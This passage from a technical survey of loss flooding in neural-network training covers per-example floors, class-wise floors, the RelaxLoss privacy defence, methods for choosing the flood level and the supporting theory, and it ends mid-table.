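Withholding data from the main model just to set floors would be wasteful. Cross-fitting avoids this by rotating the part of the data that the auxiliary model doesn't see:

1. Split the training data into n parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train an auxiliary model on the other n − 1 folds.
3. Use that model to compute a floor for every example in the fold it did not see, and store the result.
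4. Train the main model on all the data with the stored floors.

Bae and colleagues typically use five folds. With only two, each auxiliary model trains on half the data and will have a higher loss on many examples than the main model would, so the floors come out too high. More folds bring the auxiliary models closer to the main one, but the computation needed to train them grows in proportion to their number. The floors stay fixed during the main training, and several runs with different settings can reuse them. The code must keep each floor attached to its example when it shuffles the data.

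#### Correcting the auxiliary model's mistakes

An auxiliary model can be confidently wrong about a correct label. If it gives that label a probability of 0.001, the raw floor is 6.9 nats, and the main model would be trained towards the same mistake. Bae and colleagues therefore mix the auxiliary model's prediction with the recorded label. If p is the auxiliary probability of the recorded label and γ is a number between 0 and 1, then

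θ_i = −ln((1 − γ)p + γ)

| Auxiliary probability of recorded label | Floor with γ = 0 | Floor with γ = 0.1 | Floor with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.273 | 0.511 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 2.294 | 0.692 |

With γ = 0, each floor depends entirely on the auxiliary model, and with γ = 1, every floor is zero, which gives ordinary training. No floor can exceed −ln γ, however wrong the auxiliary model is. Bae and colleagues argue that γ is easier to search for than a flood level because it lies between 0 and 1. A suitable flood level depends on the scale of the loss, and the loss can be negative in tasks such as estimating when the next event will occur.

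The correction brings back some of the memorisation that the floors were meant to prevent. In the 80% example, γ = 0.5 lowers the floor on the negative labels from 1.609 to 0.511. A model that can tell the inputs apart then gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 on those examples, although the true probability is 0.2. Its expected loss on fresh labels is 0.603, only slightly better than the 0.638 with the shared floor of 0.5. The model still predicts "positive" on the negatively labelled examples only if γ is below 0.375. A high γ is therefore safer when the auxiliary model is poor, and a low γ is safer when many labels are random or wrong.

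For regression, where the model predicts a number, the correction averages the auxiliary prediction and the recorded value in the same way. If the recorded value is 10, the auxiliary prediction is 8 and γ is 0.5, the corrected prediction is 9 and the floor on the squared error is 1. Predictions of 9 and 11 both meet that floor, because the floor depends on the distance from the recorded value but not the direction. A classification floor also loses information when there are more than two classes, because it uses only the probability of the recorded label and not how the auxiliary model divided the remaining probability among the other classes.

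#### A cheaper version

Training five or ten extra networks takes a lot of compute when the main network is large. For networks such as an 18-layer ResNet, Bae and colleagues first train one auxiliary network on all the data. For each fold, they then reset its last few layers to random values and retrain with that fold left out. This is faster because the early layers already extract useful features.

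The floors are no longer strictly held-out, since every example helped train the early layers. Bae and colleagues argue that a single example usually has little influence on those layers, and that resetting the last ones removes most of what the network had memorised. On CIFAR-10, they compared the resulting floors with those from 50 separately trained networks, each of which saw 98% of the data, and found a rank correlation of 0.63, which they consider healthy. In another comparison, training ten separate networks took three to four times as long as the resetting method. The main model reached 90.81% accuracy with floors from the separate networks and 90.82% to 90.93% with floors from the resetting method.

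With a correlation of 0.63, many examples are still ranked quite differently, but accuracy didn't suffer. This suggests that the exact floors matter little on CIFAR-10, where few labels are wrong. The shortcut is riskier when a large share of the labels are wrong in a consistent way, because many examples together can shape the early layers even if a single example can't.

### Floors by class

Held-out loss is high when a label is random or when the auxiliary model has seen too few similar examples. Examples from a rare class may therefore get high floors that stop the main model from learning them, even though their labels are perfectly predictable. Bae and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adjusting γ for each class.

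*Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* takes the opposite approach and gives rare classes the lowest floors. If class k has N_k of the N training examples, every example in it gets the floor

b_k = b_base · N_k / N

The reasoning is that common classes fill most of each batch, so the model fits them quickly and starts to overfit while it is still learning the rare ones. The experiments used versions of CIFAR-10 in which the commonest class had 10 or 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and a test set with equal numbers of each. The figures are average accuracy in per cent over three runs:

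| Method | All classes, ratio 10 | All classes, ratio 100 | Rarest class, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.95 | 52.94 | 7.63 |
| Class-weighted loss | 69.96 | 49.20 | 19.23 |
| Flooding | 71.09 | 52.91 | 7.30 |
| iFlood | 70.79 | 52.56 | 5.97 |
| Class-wise flooding | 71.52 | 53.23 | 9.47 |

The evidence supports at most a small benefit from class-wise flooding. It had the highest average at both ratios, but beat ordinary training by only 0.57 and 0.29 percentage points. For these two methods, the standard deviations across runs were 0.34 to 0.63 points at ratio 10 and 0.75 to 1.16 at ratio 100. On the second-rarest class at ratio 100, class-wise flooding did slightly worse than ordinary training (20.97% against 22.07%). Class weighting, which makes mistakes on rare classes count for more, helped the rarest class far more but did 3.7 points worse overall. On a similarly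 thinned CIFAR-100, class-wise flooding gained about 0.89 points at ratio 100.

The formula also makes the floors very low. With b_base at 0.1, the highest value tested, the floors range from about 0.024 for the most common class to 0.0024 for the rarest at ratio 10, and from 0.040 to 0.0004 at ratio 100. A floor of 0.0004 discourages only probabilities above 0.9996, so the rarest class has practically no floor. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* gives this as the reason the method helped less at the higher ratio. Class frequency also doesn't measure how random the labels are. A rare disease that doctors often misdiagnose would get almost no floor, although its labels are unreliable.

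### A floor that hides who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Such attacks often work because models have lower losses on records they trained on than on other records. *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) uses a loss floor to narrow that difference.

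Like flooding, RelaxLoss applies its target, α, to the average loss of a batch rather than to each example. When the batch loss is at or above α, training takes an ordinary step. Below α, it takes a step that raises the loss in even-numbered epochs and a "posterior flattening" step in odd-numbered ones. The flattening step keeps the current probability of the recorded label and trains the model to spread the rest evenly over the other labels. For example, if the recorded label has probability 0.45 and the two others have 0.50 and 0.05, the target probabilities become 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, which make the recorded label the most probable again. This lets RelaxLoss set α much higher than flooding usually sets its target, without losing as much accuracy.

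On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tested an attack that guesses an image was in the training set if its loss is low. They measured the probability that a random training image has a lower loss than a random unseen one, which is 0.5 when the attack is no better than chance. This probability fell from 0.84 after ordinary training to 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1.0.

Uphill steps push hardest on examples with high losses. This is a drawback when the aim is accurate probabilities, but it helps RelaxLoss because it spreads out the training losses and makes them look more like the varied losses on unseen data. Among models that Chen and colleagues trained with different defences, attacks tended to be less successful on those with a larger variance in training loss (a correlation of −0.85). iFlood instead gathers the losses near b, which could give an attacker who knows b a pattern to look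 for.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence and train their own copies of the model with it. An accuracy of 50% is guessing:

| Data set and network | No defence | RelaxLoss, standard attack | RelaxLoss, attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20-layer ResNet | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 11-layer VGG | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
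| CIFAR-100, 11-layer VGG | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% |

On CIFAR-100, VGG, an older image network, lost most of its protection once the attacker knew about RelaxLoss. These figures are averages over many records, so an attacker could still identify a few people with near certainty. Top-choice test accuracy did not fall for any of the seven models, but Chen and colleagues had required this when choosing α. Unlike RelaxLoss, differentially private training can put a mathematical bound on what any attacker learns. It does this by limiting each example's gradient and adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

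## Choosing the height of the floor

A sensible floor for an average loss is at or somewhat below the irreducible loss, since a training loss far below that usually means the model has fitted noise. Nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly, so users of flooding either estimate it or try several floors and keep the one that does best on validation data.

| Way to choose b | What it needs | Main weakness |
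|---|---|---|
| Validation search | Held-out labels and a training run per candidate | Small validation sets give erratic choices |
| Known noise rate | A reliable figure for the share of wrong labels | Ignores randomness from other causes |
| Repeated labels | Several independent labels per input, for a sample of inputs | The new labels may be noisier than the training labels |
| Estimated lowest achievable error | Class probabilities or repeated labels | An error rate doesn't determine a loss |
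| Signal from training | Gradients logged during training | The signal can be faint |

Averaging the held-out losses that Bae and colleagues use as per-example floors gives another estimate, usually a little too high.

### What a validation search chose on synthetic data

Ishida and colleagues tested flooding on three artificial two-class data sets. In "two Gaussians", the classes are overlapping round clouds of points in ten dimensions. In "sinusoid", a wavy line divides the plane into two classes, and in "spiral", the classes are two interleaved arms. The researchers flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels at random and trained a network with five hidden layers for 500 epochs. The training and validation sets had only 100 points each (100 per class for the spirals), and the test set had 20,000.

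They tried floors from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, and repeated everything ten times. Early stopping here means keeping the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy instead of the last epoch. The figures are average test accuracy in per cent:

| Data set | Labels flipped | Ordinary | Flooding | Ordinary, early stopping | Flooding, early stopping |
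|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 1% | 90.52 | 92.13 | 90.41 | 92.13 |
| Two Gaussians | 5% | 84.79 | 88.03 | 85.85 | 88.15 |
| Two Gaussians | 10% | 78.44 | 83.59 | 81.09 | 83.87 |
| Spiral | 1% | 97.72 | 98.72 | 97.72 | 98.26 |
| Spiral | 5% | 89.94 | 93.90 | 91.37 | 93.51 |
| Spiral | 10% | 82.38 | 87.64 | 84.48 | 88.01 |
| Sinusoid | 1% | 94.62 | 94.66 | 94.52 | 95.42 |
| Sinusoid | 5% | 87.85 | 90.19 | 90.56 | 91.16 |
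| Sinusoid | 10% | 78.47 | 85.78 | 83.88 | 85.10 |

Flooding helped more when more labels were wrong. Without early stopping, its advantage was at most 1.6 percentage points with 1% of labels flipped, but 5.2 to 7.3 points with 10% flipped. Early stopping cut the advantage with 10% flipped to between 1.2 and 3.5 points, which means that much of flooding's benefit came from preventing damage that early stopping also prevents. Standard deviations across trials ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the small differences on the sinusoid data are uncertain.

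No spiral result exceeds 99%, 95% or 90% at the matching noise level, so Ishida and colleagues probably flipped the test labels too. The results for the two Gaussians are consistent with this. The best possible classifier would have calculated scores of 93.4%, 89.9% and 85.4% with flipped test labels, and flooding came within two points of each.

### From a noise rate to a loss level

Suppose that a share α of two-class labels is wrong at random and that the input otherwise determines the class. The best predictor then gives the true class a probability of 1 − α, and the irreducible loss is the entropy of the flips:

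H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

The entropies below are arithmetic from this formula, not experimental results. The chosen floors are averages over ten trials, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Data set | Labels flipped | Entropy of the flips | Chosen b | Chosen b, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 1% | 0.056 | 0.17 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.12) |
| Two Gaussians | 5% | 0.199 | 0.22 (0.09) | 0.23 (0.08) |
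| Two Gaussians | 10% | 0.325 | 0.32 (0.08) | 0.32 (0.11) |
| Spiral | 1% | 0.056 | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Spiral | 5% | 0.199 | 0.12 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.04) |
| Spiral | 10% | 0.325 | 0.24 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.06) |
| Sinusoid | 1% | 0.056 | 0.05 (0.04) | 0.03 (0.03) |
| Sinusoid | 5% | 0.199 | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.07) |
| Sinusoid | 10% | 0.325 | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.10) |

On the spiral and sinusoid data, the chosen floors rise with the entropy but stay below it. For the two Gaussians with 1% of labels flipped, the chosen floor is three times the entropy. The classes in that data set also overlap, which adds randomness beyond the flips. Midway between the two Gaussians, both classes are equally likely, so the best predictor has an expected loss of 0.693 there even without flipped labels.

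The irreducible loss, calculated by averaging the best predictor's loss over both clouds, is about 0.144 without flips, and 0.181, 0.290 and 0.391 with flips of 1%, 5% and 10%. The chosen floors of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.32 are each below the irreducible loss for the corresponding flip rate. The two sources of randomness together produce less loss than the sum of their separate losses, because flipping a label that was already equally likely to be either class makes it no less predictable.

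Assuming the spiral arms don't overlap, the floors chosen without early stopping were about 54% to 94% of the irreducible loss. This is probably partly because a fitted model matches its own training sample slightly better than the true probabilities do, so its training loss should be a little below the irreducible loss. Choosing a floor by accuracy also does little to penalise a low one that leaves the model's decisions unchanged. The irreducible loss is therefore more useful as an upper limit when searching for a floor than as the floor itself.

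When a fraction α of the labels in a K-class problem is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the irreducible loss rises to H(α) + α ln(K − 1). For ten classes and 10% wrong labels, it is 0.545. The per-example formula of Xie and colleagues, −ln(1 − α), gives 0.105 because it is the loss on a correctly labelled example, not the average over all examples.

Experts can estimate α by carefully rechecking a random sample of the training labels. If they find 20 mistakes among 200 labels, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. With two classes, error rates within one standard error of this estimate give an irreducible loss between about 0.28 and 0.37.

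### Estimating the lowest achievable error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it for two classes without training a model. If c_i is the probability that input i is positive, the best classifier is wrong on that input with probability min(c_i, 1 − c_i), and the Bayes error is the average of these values. The calculation doesn't use the inputs, so a hospital could provide its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without sharing patient records.

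In practice, c_i often has to be estimated from the share of annotators who choose "positive", and with few annotators the estimated Bayes error is too low on average. If 80% of annotators would choose "positive" for every input, the Bayes error is 20%, but the estimate from three annotators per input averages 16%. With one annotator per input, the estimate is always zero. If a reliable source also indicates which class is more likely for each input, Ishida and colleagues remove this bias by using the share of labels that disagree with that class as the estimate. One label per input is then enough.

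They prove that, without that extra information, the bias shrinks as the number of labels per input grows, but their guarantee is weak. For 10,000 inputs with 50 labels each, it allows a bias of up to 0.42, although the Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the bias can shrink much faster when the classes are well separated.

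The repeated labels should come from the same process as the training labels. Ishida and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 new human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways. A vision transformer (an image network) had a test error below the estimated Bayes error in all four groupings, which should be impossible. They attribute this to the labelling process. The original images were collected by searching for specific terms and shrunk afterwards, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the small, blurry versions and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from CIFAR-10H instead, the transformer's error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate. A floor based on CIFAR-10H labels would probably be too high for training on the original labels.

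A trained network's probabilities are a poor substitute for human labels. In three of four synthetic tests, networks trained on ordinary labels tended to underestimate the Bayes error, which Ishida and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Recalibrating the probabilities does not necessarily help, because Ushio and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give badly wrong estimates. For example, if half the inputs are always positive and half always negative, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers imply a Bayes error of 50% instead of zero. Ushio and colleagues also show that isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, can give estimates that converge on the true value under suitable assumptions.

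#### Why an error rate does not fix a loss level

Even the exact Bayes error doesn't determine the irreducible loss. If every input has a 10% chance of the less likely label, the Bayes error is 10% and the irreducible loss is 0.325. If instead 80% of inputs have a certain label and the rest are equally likely to have either label, the Bayes error is still 10%, but the irreducible loss is only 0.139. In general, for two classes with Bayes error β, the irreducible loss can be anywhere from 2β ln 2 to H(β).

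For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Ishida and colleagues collected repeated labels and estimated a Bayes error of 3.478% after grouping the ten classes into two. That error is compatible with an irreducible loss of either 0.048 or 0.151. Holland and Nakatani suggest combining such estimates with theory that links error to loss, so that a user could derive a floor from the drop in accuracy they can tolerate. They still say that how to set the threshold is an open question.

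When each input has several labels, averaging the entropy of each input's label shares estimates the irreducible loss directly. This estimate is also too low when there are few labels per input. In the 80% example, three annotators per input give an average estimate of 0.306, while the true value is 0.500.

### Reading the level from the gradients

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, set b to the training loss just before the model overfits. They detect that point with "gradient accordance", which measures whether a step that lowers the loss on one part of the data also lowers it on the rest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients on two groups of examples, a small step of size ε against g₁ changes the loss on the second group by about −ε g₁·g₂. Learning from the first group therefore lowers the loss on the second if the product g₁·g₂ is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

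Each batch is split by class, and each class gives one gradient. The measure is the average cosine of the angle between gradients for different classes in different batches, taken over all such pairs in part of an epoch. The cosine depends only on the directions of the gradients, not their size.

Flooding-X was tested on BERT, a pretrained language model, using automated attacks that replace words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. Under one such attack on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, accuracy was 10.8% after ordinary training, 26.4% with a floor found by searching in steps of 0.01, and 34.9% with Flooding-X. On unaltered sentences, accuracy was 92.7%, 93.4% and 93.1%, respectively.

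Flooding-X had higher accuracy than the searched floor under that attack on all five text data sets. Since both methods use the same training objective, a thorough search should have found a floor that worked about as well. The 8.5-point gap on SST-2 suggests that the search missed the best floor or that results vary considerably between runs. Liu and colleagues found that a slight change in b could greatly change resistance to attack, but they don't report how much these results varied between runs.

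On QNLI, a question-answering data set, gradient accordance changed so little during training that the start of overfitting was hard to identify. Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which sign indicates overfitting. They associate it with negative values in their definition, but when analyzing their experiments they place the rise in test loss where the measure turns from negative to positive. Anyone using a change of sign to set b should check that it coincides with a sustained rise in validation loss.

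### Floors that are too high or too low

A floor that is too high stops the model from learning real patterns. Training accuracy falls, and the model's confidence on validation data drops below its accuracy. For two classes, guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so any higher floor makes the model do worse than guessing. Ishida and colleagues found that training accuracy eventually fell as they raised the floor on every image data set they tried.

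A floor that is too low leaves training almost unchanged. The loss may reach it only near the end of the run, after validation loss has been rising for many epochs, or not at all. Holland and Nakatani trained a linear model on the sinusoid data with a floor of 0.25, but the model was too simple to reach that loss, so flooding was identical to ordinary training. In their linear experiments, very high thresholds made results arbitrarily bad, while a wide range of lower thresholds gave similar performance. If the floor is too low, overfitting usually just continues as before, so a low floor is the safer choice when the evidence is unclear.

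### What the validation score rewards

Accuracy is a weak guide for choosing a floor meant to reduce overconfidence, because it ignores confidence. When Holland and Nakatani chose the flood level by validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, they got 0.01, the lowest level they tried, in every trial. The choices can also vary between runs. For SoftAD on CIFAR-100, the average threshold was 0.22 in one set of runs and 0.34 in a later, similar set. In their linear experiments, test loss varied more predictably with the threshold than accuracy did, so validation loss is the better guide when people will use the probabilities.

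If a share α of two-class validation labels is flipped at random, the difference in accuracy between two floors is multiplied by 1 − 2α on average. With 10% of labels flipped, a true advantage of two percentage points shrinks to 1.6, so the better floor still scores higher on average but is harder to identify. If annotators instead make the same mistake throughout the training and validation sets, validation accuracy favours floors that let the model learn that mistake.

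Validation loss on noisy labels is also lower when the predicted probabilities allow for the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the true class is always clear but 10% of labels are flipped. On the noisy labels, predicting the true class with probability 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.325, while predicting it with probability 0.99 gives 0.470. On correct labels, the losses are 0.105 and 0.010, so 0.99 is better. A floor tuned on the noisy labels would therefore make the model underconfident about the truth. If the flip rate α is known and uniform, the user can correct a probability p afterwards by computing (p − α)/(1 − 2α), which turns 0.9 into 1.

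### A procedure for choosing b

1. Decide whether the model should predict the labels as annotators record them or the truth behind them. If the truth matters, have experts check the labels in the validation set.
2. Settle the batch size, data augmentation and other regularisation, since these change the training loss. Then train once without a floor and log the training loss, validation loss and validation error. If the validation loss never shows a sustained rise, a floor is probably unnecessary.
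3. Set an upper limit for b. The lowest validation loss from that run is a reasonable limit, and theory gives a related condition, that b should not exceed the test loss. Use labels from the same process as the training labels for this step, even if expert-checked ones are available, because cleaner labels would make the limit too low. If a noise rate or repeated labels give a lower estimate of the irreducible loss, check whether they capture all the randomness before using it instead.
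4. Choose about six candidates from zero to the limit. Include zero itself and the training loss at the epoch where validation loss was lowest.
5. Train each candidate with at least three random seeds, using the same seeds for all of them.
6. Compare validation loss if people will use the probabilities, or validation accuracy if they will use only the decisions. If several floors differ by less than the variation between seeds, take the lowest.
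7. If the best floor is the highest candidate, raise the limit and search again. If it is the lowest one above zero, try smaller values.
8. Check that training accuracy has not dropped unexpectedly and that confidence on validation data is close to accuracy. Then fix b and evaluate the model once on test data that played no part in the choice.

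## What theory says about why a floor helps

Existing theorems about loss floors cover how well the flooded loss estimates the loss on new data, how alternating steps move the weights, which models minimise a floored objective and whether training converges. They don't prove that a network trained with a floor will predict better than one trained without it.

### A better estimate of the loss on new data

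Ishida and colleagues compare two estimates of R, the expected loss on new data of a model fixed in advance. Ordinary training uses r, the model's average loss on a random training sample. Flooding uses |r − b| + b, which equals r when r is at or above b and 2b − r when r is below it. Their theorem states that if b ≤ R, the flooded estimate has a mean squared error no larger than that of r.

The two estimates differ only when r is below b. In that case, factoring the difference of two squares gives

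(R − r)² − (2b − r − R)² = 4(R − b)(b − r)

Neither factor on the right is negative, so the flooded estimate is at least as close to R. Averaging over all possible samples gives the theorem. For example, if R = 0.5, b = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the flooded estimate is 0.5, which equals R. If R is 0.2 instead, b is higher than R, and the flooded estimate is off by 0.3, while r is off by 0.1.

This doesn't explain why training should reverse the gradient instead of stopping. Clipping, which replaces r with b whenever r is lower, also never increases the error if b ≤ R, and its estimate can be much closer to R than flooding's. With R = 0.5, b = 0.45 and r = 0.01, the flooded estimate is 0.89 and the clipped one is 0.45.

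The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed model. In the 80% example, the best predictor's loss has a standard deviation of 0.55 on a single example and about 0.0055 when averaged over 10,000 examples. The expected loss is 0.500, so the average would have to fall nine standard deviations to reach a floor of 0.45, and the two estimates would practically never differ. In real training, r falls below the floor because the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it on that particular sample.

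The algebra still holds for a trained model whenever r < b < R, so its flooded loss is less optimistic than its training loss. But every model with a training loss of b has a flooded loss of b, whether its expected loss on new data is 0.5 or 5. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect flooding to find the better of two such models.

### Why steps down and up do not cancel

A step downhill followed by an equal step uphill might seem to return the weights to where they started. It doesn't, because the optimiser computes the second gradient at a different point. 苏剑林 (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Reduce Training Set Loss to Zero?*, derived the net movement. Let g(w) be the gradient at weights w, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. With step size α, the two steps are

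w₁ = w₀ − α g(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ + α g(w₁)

For small α, g(w₁) is approximately g(w₀) − αH g(w₀). Substituting this into the second step gives

w₂ ≈ w₀ − α²H g(w₀) = w₀ − (α²/2) ∇‖g(w₀)‖²

The last equality holds because the gradient of the squared gradient norm is 2Hg. The pair of steps therefore acts like one small step that shrinks the gradient. Going uphill first gives the same result at this level of approximation. In the earlier one-weight example, a downhill and an uphill step together multiply x by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which matches the formula.

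At a fixed loss, a smaller gradient usually means a flatter region. In a valley with loss kx²/2, where k is the curvature, the squared gradient is 2kb wherever the loss equals b. With b = 0.05, it is 10 in a steep valley with k = 100 and 0.1 in a gentle one with k = 1. If other weights can change k, reducing the gradient while the loss stays near b moves the model towards gentler valleys. At a training loss of zero, the gradient is zero in both valleys, so it no longer distinguishes them.

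Flatness might improve predictions because the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss. If their minima are a distance δ apart, a model at the training minimum has a loss on new data about kδ²/2 above the lowest value, where k is the curvature. This excess is small when the curvature is small.

#### The exact result and its conditions

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, give an exact result in place of the approximation. If the loss is below the floor at one step and above it at the next, the two updates together equal one step of size α² on a finite-difference version of the gradient penalty. An uphill step followed by a downhill one gives a "forward" difference, which compares the current gradient with the gradient at a point slightly uphill. The opposite order gives a "backward" difference,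 which compares it with the gradient at a point slightly downhill.

In their experiments with an explicit gradient penalty, the forward version gave better test accuracy than the backward one. That finding is hard to apply to flooding because the steps in a strictly alternating run can be grouped into either down-up or up-down pairs, so neither version describes the run better.

The result assumes that every step uses the whole data set, the step size is constant, there is no momentum and the loss crosses the floor at each step. The movement is also slow because it is proportional to the square of the step size, so cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the movement per pair of steps 100 times smaller.

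Karakida and colleagues also prove that a forward-difference penalty favours sparse solutions, which have few large coefficients, in diagonal linear networks. These are simple models in which each coefficient is the difference between two squared weights. The proof doesn't show that flooding finds sparse solutions, because it assumes an explicit penalty and training that ends with an exact fit to the data, which a floor prevents.

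#### What mini-batches add

When the two steps use different mini-batches, the gradients no longer nearly cancel. If the first step goes down on batch A and the second goes up on batch B, then

w₂ ≈ w₀ − α(g_A − g_B) − α²H_B g_A

where g_A and g_B are the batch gradients at w₀ and H_B is the Hessian for batch B. The middle term is proportional to α, so with small steps it can easily outweigh the flatness term. It isn't pure noise either, since it includes the tendency of batch-wise flooding to bring batch losses closer together. Some of flooding's benefit could come from that effect instead of from flatness.

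#### Evidence from trained networks

Karakida and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a floor of 0.05. The gradient norm began to fall around the tenth epoch, when the loss was close to the floor. Higher initial learning rates led to smaller gradients at the end, as the theory predicts. But ordinary training ended with gradients close to zero at every learning rate, so a small gradient can't explain why a flooded network would predict better than an ordinary one. Comparing gradient norms is informative only between models with similar training losses.

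Ishida and colleagues compared a flooded network at the end of training with the same network when a batch loss first fell below the floor. They plotted the loss while changing the weights along one direction. The test loss was lower and flatter around the final network, which they offer as a possible reason the floor helps. The plot doesn't show how the loss changes in other directions.

苏剑林 also tried a version without a floor, in which every downhill step is followed by a smaller uphill one from the start of training. With downhill steps of size ε₁ and uphill steps of size ε₂, this approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ε₁ε₂/(2(ε₁ − ε₂)) times the squared gradient norm. It sometimes gave a slight improvement in brief, informal trials, but adding the penalty directly worked better.

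#### Flatness depends on how the model is written

The same predictions can come from flat or sharp regions of the loss. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u·v and the best product is 1. The model makes identical predictions with u = v = 1 and with u = 10 and v = 0.1. For the loss (uv − 1)²/2, the sum of the curvatures in the two weights is u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to construct networks that predict well but are arbitrarily sharp.

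Flatness is therefore not necessary for good predictions, but it can still be a useful sign of them in networks trained in the usual way. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, cite a large empirical comparison in which sharpness-based measures had the highest correlation with performance on new data.

Their results show that "flat" can mean several things. They study sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original weights. They prove that, for small steps and when the minima form a connected surface, SAM reduces the largest curvature if it uses the whole data set, but the sum of the curvatures if it uses one example at a time. Reducing one rather than the other can lead to different minima. Flooding uses different updates, so the proofs don't apply to it, but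 its batch size might similarly affect the kind of flatness it leads to.

### Which models a floored objective prefers

Minimising cross-entropy usually also reduces mistakes. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) asks when "criterion collapse" occurs, meaning that optimising one criterion necessarily optimises another. A criterion is any rule that turns the distribution of losses into one number, such as the mean.

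Collapse is almost automatic when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If e is the error rate and f is any fixed function, the average of f(loss) is

f(0) + e·(f(1) − f(0))

Minimising this gives either the lowest or the highest possible error rate, unless f(0) = f(1).

Cross-entropy takes many values, so criteria based on it can differ more. Holland nevertheless proves that collapse is unavoidable for a large family of one-sided criteria, which always count a higher loss as worse. As any of these criteria approaches its minimum, the error rate approaches the lowest possible. The family includes the tilted loss, which gives extra weight to high losses. The theorem covers two-class problems with common convex losses and assumes that the model can represent any measurable function.

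Flooding and SoftAD are two-sided, because they penalise losses that are too low as well as too high. Holland proves that each method has a threshold at which no classifier that minimises its criterion has the lowest possible error. This could be useful if someone wants to trade accuracy for another goal, such as fairness or privacy. However, the proof uses thresholds that nobody would choose for ordinary classification.

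Holland's proof assumes that perfect classification is possible. With the logistic loss, a perfect classifier's loss on any example is at most 0.693, the loss for a score of zero, and Holland sets the threshold above that level. For a per-example criterion like SoftAD's, the threshold is 1.313, the loss for a wrong answer with a score of 1. A classifier that gets every example wrong with that score meets the threshold exactly, which no perfect classifier can do.

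If labels are perfectly predictable and the model is flexible enough, every minimiser under a shared per-example loss floor below 0.693 is a perfect classifier. Imperfect classifiers can also be minimisers if the floor applies to the average loss instead.

Holland's experiments used much lower thresholds than his proof. Over five trials on four image data sets, the thresholds chosen by validation accuracy averaged 0.01 to 0.05 for flooding and 0.01 to 0.19 for SoftAD. Test accuracy was about the same as with three one-sided criteria, but average test loss tended to be far lower. This is evidence that two-sided criteria can reduce overconfidence without losing accuracy, though the theorem doesn't explain this result.

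#### What perfect per-example floors would achieve

Bae and colleagues prove a proposition about AdaFlood that assumes ideal floors, meaning that each example's floor equals the loss of the best available model, f*, on that example. The AdaFlood objective for f* then equals the ordinary training loss of f*, L*, and no model can have a lower value. A model that memorises the data and has zero loss on every example has an objective of 2L*. In the 80% example, the expected values are 0.500 for the best predictor and 1.000 for the memorising model.

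The proposition shows that f* is one minimiser, but training might find another. Any model that matches the floors on the training examples has the same objective value as f*, whatever it predicts on other inputs. Under ordinary flooding with b = L*, the objective is also L* for f* and 2L* for the memorising model. The advantage of per-example floors is that fewer models meet them than meet a single floor on the average loss.

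In practice, the floors come from an imperfect auxiliary model. If every floor is c times its ideal value, the memorising model has an objective of 2cL*, while the best model has L* when c is at most 1 and (2c − 1)L* when c is higher. The best model therefore has the lower objective only if c is greater than one half. Bae and colleagues show that doubled floors still favour the best model (3L* against 4L*), while halved floors give a tie.

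AdaFlood's correction factor γ can lower floors to less than half their ideal value. In the 80% example with γ = 0.5, the best predictor has an expected objective of 0.500 and the memorising model has 0.373, so the memorising model wrongly ranks ahead. With γ = 0.1, the memorising model's objective is 0.827, and the best predictor ranks ahead of it again. A model that meets the floors exactly would have a lower objective than either, but its losses would match the best predictor's only if the floors were ideal.

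### Whether training converges

Flooding reverses the gradient when the loss falls below the floor, and the resulting jump complicates convergence proofs. Holland and Nakatani prove stationarity results for both flooding and SoftAD, meaning that the gradient of some objective becomes small.

| | SoftAD | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
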